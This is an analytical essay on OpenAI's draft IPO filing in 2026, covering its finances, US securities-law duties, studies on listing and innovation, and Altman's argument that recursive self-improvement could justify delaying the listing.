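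The leaked accounts raise a similar doubt. In both 2024 and 2025, the direct cost of serving customers plus sales and marketing slightly exceeded OpenAI's revenue, leaving nothing for research. The cost of serving customers fell from 72% of revenue to 57%, which seems to support OpenAI's argument, but sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. Zitron wrote that he did not see how the company could become sustainable. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million on higher revenue than OpenAI's, so a leading AI company does not have to lose as much as OpenAI does.

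OpenAI forecasts that in 2027 its revenue will rise by $70 billion and its cash burn will fall by $5 billion. Spending could therefore rise by only about $65 billion, or 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. This estimate is rough because it compares cash with accounting costs. Still, OpenAI would have to add revenue faster than costs for a whole year, which it did not do in its latest reported quarter. Its growth makes a large investment in computing reasonable, but the results so far do not show that it needs to spend as much as it plans.

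## Why OpenAI filed while saying it might stay private

OpenAI's need for capital explains why it would prepare an IPO, but not why it might then stay private. In December 2025, Altman discussed the drawbacks of an IPO with Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast. Kantrowitz asked whether he would take OpenAI public before funding pressure required it. Altman replied that there was "a whole bunch of things at play here", according to Benzinga.

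In the same interview, Altman said, "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*, Fortune). He was excited "in some ways" for OpenAI itself to be public, but thought that in others "it'd be really annoying". He liked the idea that public investors could share in the company's growth, and he admitted that OpenAI would be very late to list compared with earlier companies.

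OpenAI's June statement did not explain what would be "easier as a private company". Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* took the phrase as a hint that the company's conversion to a for-profit business was unfinished. That is unlikely, since OpenAI completed its reorganisation in October 2025 and defeated Musk's court challenge to it three weeks before the announcement. Altman has argued that self-improving AI could be a reason to wait. The other advantages of staying private come mostly from securities law and would apply to any company.

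### What a listed company has to do

A listed US company publishes three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the accounts in each, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). Quarterly reports are due within 40 days of quarter-end for larger established companies and 45 days for the rest, according to Mondaq. OpenAI can currently choose which figures to publish and when. If it were listed, it could still advertise its annualised revenue, but investors could check that figure against certified accounts a few weeks later.

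The SEC may lighten this duty. On May 5, 2026, it proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to get more companies to go public and stay public. It was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that several Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Even if the SEC adopts the change, OpenAI may not qualify, because the SEC has asked whether it should offer the choice only to certain groups, such as smaller companies, according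 to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*.

A listed company must also report certain events on Form 8-K, often within four business days. These include signing or ending a major contract, buying another business, replacing the auditor, and the arrival or departure of a director or top executive. The company must also publish a copy of any major contract it signs. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that these duties would remain under six-monthly reporting. OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could negotiate the next one more easily if suppliers could not read the last. But its contracts are only partly private now, because many of its partners are listed. Amazon, for example, published its investment contract with OpenAI with a few redactions.

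As a private company, OpenAI can also choose who sees its forecasts of revenue and cash burn. It gives them to large investors, and the public learns of them only through leaks. If it went public, an SEC rule called Regulation FD would generally bar it from giving important information to selected investors without publishing it, unless they had agreed to keep it confidential.

Shareholder lawsuits are a larger risk for a listed company. Investors in a private company can sue for fraud, but they usually have to prove that somebody misled them deliberately or recklessly and that they relied on the false statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers in an IPO sue the company over a seriously misleading statement in the S-1 without proving intent. Once the shares trade, courts generally presume that investors relied on the market price and that the price reflected the company's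 public statements, so thousands of people can sue together even if none of them read the misleading statement. OpenAI's plans also depend on very ambitious revenue forecasts. In 1995, Congress gave companies some legal protection for forecasts, but it excluded those made in connection with an IPO.

A listing produces a daily share price, though no law requires one. Between the tender offer of October 2025 and the funding round of early 2026, OpenAI had no official share price. SpaceX's market value passed $2.5 trillion in its first week of trading, according to *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026). A price that moves this much changes the value of employees' pay from day to day. Shareholders can also sue over their losses if the price falls sharply after bad news.

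Finally, a private company can largely choose its owners, because its agreements with shareholders usually restrict sales, whereas anybody can buy shares in a listed company. When a listed company asks shareholders to vote, the SEC's proxy rules set out what it must tell them. Anyone who owns 5% or more must disclose the stake. Directors, officers and holders of 10% or more must report their trades and cannot keep profits from short-term ones, as LawCast's *Section 12(g) Registration* (2021) explains. Microsoft's stake is well above both thresholds. Chosen owners are not always more patient, though. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, are also OpenAI's suppliers, so they have their own reasons to want it to keep spending.

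### The limit on shareholder numbers

A company can lose much of this privacy without an IPO. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it must register its shares with the SEC and start reporting publicly if, on the last day of its financial year, it has:

- more than $10 million in assets, and
- a class of shares with either 2,000 or more holders of record, or 500 or more who are not accredited investors.

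It then has 120 days to register, according to the SEC. If OpenAI crossed the limit on December 31, 2026, it would have to register by April 30, 2027. Registration would require OpenAI to file public reports, but not to list its shares or sell new ones. It could therefore take on most of the burdens of a public company without raising any money.

Altman said in December 2025 that OpenAI would "cross all of the shareholder limits and stuff at some point". Even a company of its size may not have crossed them yet, because the law counts fewer people than actually own shares. It excludes employees who received their shares as pay. It also counts only "holders of record", the names on the company's own register, and shares held through a broker generally appear there under a single name, as Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers* explains. A fund that pools money from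 1,000 wealthy clients would therefore usually count as one holder, unless the company used it mainly to get around the limit.

OpenAI could therefore have thousands of employee shareholders and still be below the limit, even after raising $3 billion from individuals through banks in March 2026. It has not published its number of holders of record, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is. The closer OpenAI gets, the less it gains by postponing an IPO, because it would soon have to publish its accounts anyway.

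### Does going public harm research?

Economists have tried to find out whether these burdens make companies less innovative. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing a company before and after its IPO is misleading, because companies often go public just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private.

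This creates another problem, because a company might withdraw if its research is going badly. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each filing. Suppose two similar companies file in the same year. The market falls after the first files, so it withdraws, but does not fall after the second files, and the second goes public. The fall had nothing to do with either company's research. So if, across many such pairs, the companies that went public innovate differently over the next five years from those that withdrew, the listing probably caused the difference. Bernstein also checked index movements at other times, when they could not affect the decision to list, and found that they did not predict later innovation.

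The study covered nearly 2,000 companies that filed between 1985 and 2003, and nearly 40,000 patents, according to a summary for Stanford's business school (Andrews, 2013). Bernstein measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field. Going public reduced patent quality by about 40% but did not change the number of patents. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that had gone public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%.

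Newly listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other businesses. Purchased patents accounted for almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after the IPO, and were better than those they developed themselves. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that market pressure on managers was part of the cause. The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), put it at about 50%. A separate study of new products, described in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), also found that companies' innovations were less groundbreaking after an IPO, though they introduced more of them.

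Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared investment by listed US companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and reacted less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices respond strongly to earnings news. The researchers took this as a sign that pressure for short-term results distorts investment. However, their database of private companies has no figures for research spending, as Acharya and Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) points out, so the result is weak evidence about research. *Financial Dependence and Innovation* also cites three studies that found listed companies more responsive to opportunities than private ones.

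Acharya and Xu's own results are less favourable to staying private. Using data from 1994 to 2004, they matched 2,214 private companies with listed companies of the closest size in the same industry. In industries that depend on outside finance, the listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than the private ones. They did no better in industries whose companies generate enough cash to pay for their investments.

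The listed companies might have been better to begin with, so Acharya and Xu also studied companies close to Nasdaq's thresholds for delisting a stock. Companies just above and just below a threshold should be similar in most other ways. In industries that need outside finance, the companies that lost their listing then invested less in innovation and produced less of it. Losing the listing made no difference in other industries.

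In Acharya and Xu's account, companies that depend on outside finance benefit from listing mainly because it makes money easier to raise. OpenAI depends on outside finance more than almost any company in history, but it has so far raised that money privately. Acharya and Xu's database included private companies with revenue as low as $5 million, and few of those could have raised billions without a listing. Their result will apply better to OpenAI if private investors become unwilling to cover its cash burn.

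Bernstein's findings also apply only loosely to OpenAI. Patent citations are a poor measure of its research, since much of its most valuable work is models and training methods that it keeps secret. An IPO makes many inventors rich enough to leave, but OpenAI's employees have already sold billions of dollars of shares. The Foundation's control also protects managers from hostile takeovers, one of the pressures Bernstein thought might make them cautious. All three differences suggest a listing would harm OpenAI's research less than the 40% figure implies.

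The studies make it plausible that research is easier in a private company, but they do not show that a company short of cash should stay private. For OpenAI, they support staying private while private funding is available and listing before that funding runs out.

### The argument for filing early

A company that may want to wait can still have good reasons to file. One is that an IPO takes months. Anthropic's took nearly six, and in Bernstein's 2011 draft paper, companies took about four months on average after filing to either go public or withdraw. If OpenAI waited for a good market before submitting its first draft filing, it would probably take about half a year to reach investors, compared with weeks if it had already filed.

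Filing also costs little compared with what an IPO could raise. OpenAI has not published what its draft cost. It has to pay lawyers and accountants, but it already had audited accounts for 2025, and the SEC's registration fee is due only with the public filing. A hypothetical cost of $50 million would be less than 0.1% of a $60 billion offering.

The next premise is that good markets don't last. Bernstein found that companies were much more likely to withdraw their IPOs if the Nasdaq fell soon after they filed, and almost a third of the withdrawals in his sample came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. This shows that a good market can end quickly, but not that it usually ends before a company starting from scratch can list. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic still found eager buyers in November, so a company that sent its first draft in June had time to list that year, though OpenAI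 could not have known this when it filed.

OpenAI was also the last of three large AI companies heading for the stock market when it announced its draft, as Fortune (2026) noted. If all three wanted money from the same investors, being ready late could be expensive. Anthropic's announcement a week earlier probably did not cause OpenAI's filing, though, since press reports say OpenAI was already drafting its prospectus in May.

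These premises support having a draft ready. They do not show that OpenAI should use it soon.

### When the option is worth its cost

A simple example shows how much such an option can be worth. Suppose OpenAI wants to raise $60 billion and its business is really worth $852 billion before the new money. There are two possible outcomes:

- In the good outcome, the stock market briefly values OpenAI at $1 trillion. With a finished draft it can sell shares at that price.
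- In the bad outcome, this never happens, and OpenAI raises the $60 billion later at a valuation of $852 billion.

Without a finished draft, OpenAI would miss the good market and raise the money at $852 billion in both cases.

If OpenAI sells at $1 trillion, existing shareholders keep 1,000/1,060 of the company, or 94.3%. With the new cash the company is worth $912 billion, so their part is worth about $860.4 billion instead of $852 billion. They gain $8.4 billion, at the expense of the new shareholders who paid too much. Filing is worthwhile if:

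probability of the good outcome × gain > cost of filing

If filing costs $50 million, it breaks even when the good outcome has a probability of only 0.6%. If the probability is 10%, the expected gain is about $840 million, or 17 times the cost.

However, OpenAI would also have less time to benefit from being private. If it valued that lost time at $7.4 billion, the net gain from listing in the good market would be only $1 billion. If it valued the lost time at more than $8.4 billion, it would not list even in the good market, and the draft would be a waste of money. The table shows how likely the good outcome has to be for filing to break even.

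| Cost of filing | If the net gain is $8.4 billion | If the net gain is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.6% | 5% |
| $500 million | 6% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 12% | 100% |

The two higher cost estimates allow for indirect costs, such as managers' time and damage from leaks. The probability should include only good markets that would end before a company that hadn't filed a draft could get through the SEC's review. If a good market lasted a year, for example, OpenAI could file after it began and still get the high price.

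Even so, filing makes sense under a wide range of assumptions for any company that might list within about a year, so it is weak evidence of when OpenAI intended to list. It does suggest that OpenAI thought it might use the draft, since the option to list has no value to a company that would refuse to do so at any price.

### Objections to filing early

One objection to filing early is that a company preparing an IPO has to be careful about what it says in public. If the SEC decides that the company has promoted its shares too early, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. These limits apply once a company starts preparing an offering, even before it sends the SEC a draft, so filing early adds little to them. But a company that prepares for a year has to be careful that whole time, which is awkward for OpenAI because its chief executive often speaks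 about the company's future.

The limits don't seem to have restricted OpenAI much in practice. On the day it announced its draft, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a long essay, *Built to benefit everyone: our plan*, which Wealth Professional described as an implicit investor pitch. Companies may keep publishing ordinary business information while they prepare an IPO, and OpenAI had published ambitious plans for years.

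A more practical problem is that the accounts in the draft go out of date, so OpenAI has to keep adding newer figures if it wants to be able to list quickly. The description of the business and most of the answers to the SEC's comments can still be used after the accounts expire.

An announced filing can also raise expectations that the company then fails to meet. Investors may take a long wait as a sign of trouble, and employees may postpone selling shares or changing jobs. OpenAI limited this risk by writing that a listing might be "a while" away, though Rogelberg still described the IPO as "imminent" 11 days later. An abandoned filing does not seem to harm a company's research. According to Andrews's description of Bernstein's study, companies that withdrew their IPOs after filing kept innovating at about the same level as before.

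### The tender offer of 2026

Employees are often the people who most want an IPO. Many OpenAI employees had fully earned their shares some time ago, and a company at that stage faces pressure to let them sell, Javier Avalos, chief executive of the data company Caplight, said in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The longer a company stays private, the more likely its employees are to owe tax on shares they cannot easily sell.

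OpenAI had been planning another tender offer since its March funding round. News of it came out in June, around the time of the filing, with a reported price of $687.69 a share. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the deal, reported that by August 11 OpenAI had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at the March valuation of $852 billion. CNBC confirmed the sale, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. At the reported price, $7 billion would buy about 10 million shares, or 0.8% of the company.

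Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier tender offers, but this time OpenAI bought them with its own money. This added no new names to the shareholder register, whereas outside buyers would have counted towards the limit of 2,000. But the purchase cost OpenAI almost as much as it had burned in all of 2025, and about a third of what it was still trying to raise privately in December 2026.

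Reporters disagreed about what the deal meant for the IPO. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* suggested it could be another sign that OpenAI was in no hurry to list. 赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* took it as a sign that the company was actively preparing to list. Either could be right, since employees want to sell some shares whether the IPO is six months or two years away. Stripe, Databricks and SpaceX used similar sales while they put off going public.

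OpenAI's three tender offers since 2024 have let employees sell about $15 billion of shares, which has eased the pressure for an early IPO but not ended it. Some employees may prefer to wait and sell at a higher price after a listing. That may be why Anthropic's staff sold less in a similar offer in 2026 than investors reportedly wanted to buy.

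## Altman's argument that self-improving AI could delay the IPO

On the day OpenAI announced its draft S-1, Altman told employees that self-improving AI could delay the IPO, a reason the public statement had left out. He sent the message on Slack on Monday, June 8, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). The Information published parts of it two days later, and the other press accounts rely on that report. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the message, telling Reuters that it had nothing to add to its public statement.

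Altman expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", though many things could move the date within that range. One was recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI creates better AI and each generation speeds up the next. RSI could lead to a "takeoff", a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating. Altman wrote that the faster the takeoff looked likely to be, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO". PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* quotes him as saying that "technology and the world may change in surprising ways", which might give OpenAI good reasons to be private at the time. He added that the cost of computing could bring the IPO forward.

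None of the published passages predicts a takeoff or gives a date for one. "Within the next year" ran until June 2027, so a listing in the first half of 2027 could still fall within Altman's range.

To get from a possible takeoff to a later IPO, the argument needs four premises:

- AI may soon speed up its own development sharply.
- Any share price set before then would soon be badly wrong.
- A listed company would be less free to act during the takeoff.
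- OpenAI can fund itself privately until the takeoff is over.

Altman's published words only hint at most of this, but without something like these premises a takeoff would be no reason to stay private.

### Degrees of self-improvement

AI researchers use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for very different things. In June 2025 Altman described AI that merely helps scientists as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) reported that he acknowledged this differed from a system that updates its own code with no human involvement.

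At the lowest level, a researcher has an idea and a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) carries it out. A more capable system can do a whole research task under direction, and OpenAI calls this an "automated research intern". OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. At the highest level, AI would improve itself without people.

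None of these levels guarantees a takeoff. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build a model that doubles the speed of its research, and every later model doubles the speed again. The next model takes six months, the one after that three, and the lab could build any number of generations in under 24 months. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation still takes 12 months. Economists are studying which effect is stronger. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a short paper in its *Notes* in July 2026 on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

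### How near a takeoff looks

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set out to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction". In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target by its own metrics, according to Fortune (2026).

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had earlier described a harder test than this. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he wanted to prove that the intern could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article, reports company figures showing that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. A system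 that fails more than half of such tasks on its own can still be very useful under supervision, so OpenAI probably met the target as worded in September, but it is less clear that it met Pachocki's version.

The company also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. This measure of the agents' work does not show how much faster the research goes, since some of that work may be of little use and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

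Anthropic's figures raise the same difficulty. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher could do. According to Huxiu, METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend, though Huxiu notes that there could be other explanations.

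The 2028 target is vague too. In their plan published on June 8, Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI might by then do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". In *Weekly links June 16th, 2026*, the blogger Moncarz (2026) called the passage "very scary". But OpenAI could meet that version of the target without an AI that sets its own research questions, let alone one that improves itself without people.

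The best evidence of an actual speed-up came in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal measurements of "log-perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the score is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

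OpenAI tested how well its models predicted code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A perfect predictor would score zero. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was conceivable as soon as 2027.

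The METR paper *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would lower its log-perplexity from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five to six months.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is a sevenfold speed-up in AI progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the score barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining, mainly by teaching models to reason step by step. The slow early trend therefore understates how fast AI was improving before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects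 that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

The curve also does not show what caused the faster decline. OpenAI says that Codex, its coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining, according to Huxiu, but larger computers or better data could also have lowered the scores. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers had made several changes within a few months, including using more computing power to run their models, so that acceleration may not have come from research done by AI. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded from OpenAI's data only that pretraining is still not plateauing.

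AI clearly does a growing share of the work in AI research, but nobody has shown that the process sustains itself. Altman's argument depends only on a takeoff being a serious possibility, and the evidence for that was stronger in November than when he wrote to his staff.

### Would an early price be wrong?

A price set before a takeoff would almost certainly turn out wrong, but so does nearly every price of an uncertain business. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that OpenAI will be worth $4 trillion after a takeoff and an 80% chance that there will be no takeoff and it will be worth $600 billion. A fair price today is:

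0.2 × $4 trillion + 0.8 × $600 billion = $1.28 trillion

The price will be either far too low or about twice what it should be, but neither buyers nor sellers have an advantage when they agree on it.

Waiting helps existing shareholders if OpenAI knows something that investors do not. Suppose OpenAI concludes from its unreleased models that the real chance of a takeoff is 40%, which would make the company worth $1.96 trillion. If it sells $60 billion of new shares at the investors' valuation, the buyers get about 4.5% of a company worth $2.02 trillion including their cash. Those shares are worth about $90 billion, so existing shareholders lose about $30 billion.

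OpenAI would lose just as much by selling the same shares privately at that price. It sold $122 billion of shares in March and was trying to sell another $20 billion in December. The worry about price is therefore a reason to sell few shares before a takeoff, whether publicly or privately. One advantage of staying private is that a company can show unreleased models to a few investors in confidence and ask for a higher price. Listing would let it sell a small number of shares at first and more at the market price once the takeoff has begun.

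### Freedom to act, and the "ill-advised moment"

In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave a different reason for waiting. He told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, in an interview on September 11, published the next day, that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment to ..." (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Three days before the interview, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

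In June Altman wrote about how unpredictable the technology was. In September he talked about work on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and about cooperation with governments. "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company," he said (quoted in Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He did not mention RSI in the published quotations, but he warned against actions that would risk "losing control of the future to AI", one of the main fears about a takeoff.

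Altman also said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". One such decision would be to pause when its models reach new levels of capability, which he said the company had discussed. If a pause stopped OpenAI's growth for the first quarter of 2027, and growth then resumed at the roughly 30% a quarter that its forecast requires, revenue for the year would be about $80 billion instead of $105 billion.

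At a listed company, a pause could also lower the share price and lead to lawsuits, though shareholders would need to show more than a disappointing decision. They might, for example, point to a misleading statement about the company's plans. But OpenAI already has shareholders who want it to grow, and because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh its public purpose whether or not it is listed. A listing would add to the pressure on managers, but they would still have the right to pause.

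On September 12, the day Fortune published Altman's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Anthropic published its S-1 six weeks later. Investors knew that Amodei wanted slower development, but they still paid more than the top of the planned price range for the company's shares.

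This is good evidence that a company can call for a slowdown and still list successfully, but weaker evidence that a listed company would carry one out, because Anthropic had been public for less than three weeks by early December. Anthropic's founders also hold special shares that largely protect them from other shareholders, so even if Anthropic paused, that would not show that a company without such protection could pause too.

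### Two labs with the same discovery

Altman's argument also assumes that secrecy would be valuable during a takeoff and that a listing would take it away. The table compares two hypothetical labs, one listed on Nasdaq and one private, that each find on April 1 that their newest model has doubled the speed of their research. It shows roughly what US law and stock exchange rules would require of each lab, assuming the discovery is important enough to affect an investor's decisions.

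| What the lab does next | Listed lab | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | Nasdaq expects prompt publication of important news, except in unusual circumstances. The quarterly report due in mid-May must cover any likely material effect on the business. | It owes the public nothing. Large investors get whatever their contracts promise. |
| Tells one large investor | It must tell everyone at the same time, unless the investor agrees to keep the news confidential. | It can tell whomever it likes. |
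| Sells new shares to the public | It must publish the news first. | It would need an IPO, with the news in its S-1. |
| Sells new shares privately | It must tell the buyers and can ask them to keep the news confidential. | The same |
| Buys shares from employees | It must make sure the sellers know, or wait. | The same |

The listed lab has less control over timing. Form 8-K doesn't specifically require it to report a research breakthrough, but it would struggle to avoid disclosing one past mid-May. Even then, it could probably say that AI had substantially sped up its research without explaining the method or naming the model. Competitors would gain valuable information by learning that the speed-up was possible, but they wouldn't learn how to copy it.

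A private lab has more freedom to keep a breakthrough secret until its shares change hands. Fraud rules also cover private sales, so the lab cannot buy stock cheaply from people who do not know about the breakthrough. OpenAI was in a similar position in its 2026 tender offer, when it bought shares from current and former employees at the March price. Former employees in particular may not have known how quickly its unreleased models were improving.

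Some duties would be the same for both labs because they depend on the models a company builds. According to METR's list, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules or codes for developers of the most advanced models. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A lab would not have to include a doubling of research speed in such a summary unless it had assessed the doubling as part of a catastrophic risk.

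Securities law is poorly suited to showing outsiders what OpenAI is doing during a takeoff, since it requires companies to publish what matters to investors. This weakens an argument a critic could make against Altman, that OpenAI should list before a takeoff because that is when outsiders most need to see what it is doing. OpenAI released its pretraining scores voluntarily as a private company, three days after Anthropic was due to start trading. Anthropic had published nothing comparable. "More than Anthropic did!" wrote Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes.

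However, OpenAI can stop publishing its scores at any time, while a listed company has to keep reporting and is liable for misleading statements. A listing would add some scrutiny that OpenAI could not opt out of, mostly of its finances and business risks. Laws on AI safety could require more relevant information from both listed and private labs.

### Can OpenAI afford to wait?

The most serious problem for the argument is OpenAI's need for money, which Altman himself raised in the Slack message. A lab that automates research replaces some of its researchers' work with computing, and it can run many more experiments at once if it has the chips. OpenAI said in 2025 that its automated researcher would need hundreds of thousands of chips. A faster takeoff would give OpenAI a stronger reason to stay private, but it would also raise the costs OpenAI had to cover while private.

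OpenAI's cash may not last long enough. If its own forecasts are right and it raises no new money, it will run out about six months after its target date for the AI researcher. If revenue only doubles in 2027 and spending does not fall to match, it will run out a month before that date. PitchBook (2026) counted $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations and warned that these were fixed while revenue was not.

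One reply is that better research could reduce the need for computing. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using computing more efficiently. But a lab that can train a model for half the price may train a bigger one instead. OpenAI's published plans suggest it would do so, since its computing budget grew in the same months that its pretraining became more productive.

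A better reply is that evidence of a takeoff would make private investors eager to invest. They backed the March round without such evidence, and OpenAI could show new results confidentially to a few large funds. This might well work for a year or two. Raising money would be harder if the takeoff coincided with a pause, because OpenAI would be asking for more money while holding back the products meant to earn it.

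The argument also assumes that the takeoff will end, but Altman has not said how anyone would recognise the end. OpenAI could therefore use the same argument to postpone an IPO indefinitely, as long as private investors kept funding the company.

### A convenient reason to wait

Altman's argument arguably suits a company that wants a better price. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* made this point in June, arguing that Anthropic's growth looked stronger, OpenAI was still burning cash, and listing then could have lowered OpenAI's valuation. Two weeks after the Slack message, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. According to Ma, a top consideration at the time was the performance of SpaceX's shares, which had jumped after its IPO and then fallen quickly. Altman also wanted a valuation of $1 trillion.

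Altman's argument was convenient, but it may also have been sincere. He had talked about recursive self-improvement a year before OpenAI filed, and in August he told TIME that safety was more important than momentum, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). He may have believed both that a takeoff was a good reason to stay private and that market conditions were bad for an IPO.

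If price is the main reason for the delay, OpenAI should list when the market improves, however fast its research is going, but if RSI is the main reason, signs of faster research should push the date back. Those signs grew stronger between June and November, yet OpenAI reportedly still planned to list in the first half of 2027. That is also when OpenAI's models, improving at the pace METR measured, could reach the level at which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, if a model scoring 0.76 existed by autumn 2026. So far, the timetable fits price and the need for capital better than it fits a fear of listing during a takeoff.

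Altman's rule also creates a problem for potential investors. If OpenAI prefers to stay private when a fast takeoff looks likely, its decision to list suggests either that its managers expect slower progress or that they need the money too much to wait. Investors who know this should offer less for the shares. OpenAI could reassure them by continuing to publish its pretraining scores up to the IPO, so that they could judge the pace of its research.

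## Who would control OpenAI after a listing

In September, Altman said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. After a listing, that freedom would depend partly on whether new shareholders could replace the people who make those decisions. Shareholders of an ordinary listed company can, because they elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's shareholders do not have that power, and a listing would not by itself give it to them.

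### Shares, votes and board seats

A share can carry a claim on the company's value, a vote on shareholder matters, and a say in who sits on the board. Companies can split these rights among different classes of shares. OpenAI gave the OpenAI Foundation a special class, Class N, with the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the business that would go public. The terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state.

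| Right | Who has it | What selling new shares to the public would change |
|---|---|---|
| Owning part of the company | The Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors | Everyone's percentage would fall |
| Voting to remove directors | The Foundation alone, or two-thirds of shareholders' votes | New holders could join the vote if their shares carried one |
| Appointing directors | The Foundation | Nothing |
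| Halting the release of a model | The Foundation's safety committee | Nothing |

The Foundation's stake fell from 26% of the business in October 2025 to about 22% after the March 2026 round, assuming it bought no new shares. If OpenAI then raised $60 billion from the public at a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion, the Foundation would own about 21%. Its power to appoint directors would stay the same, because that power comes with the Class N shares. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to keep a minimum number of ordinary shares, so it could apparently sell most of them to pay for charitable work and still choose the whole board.

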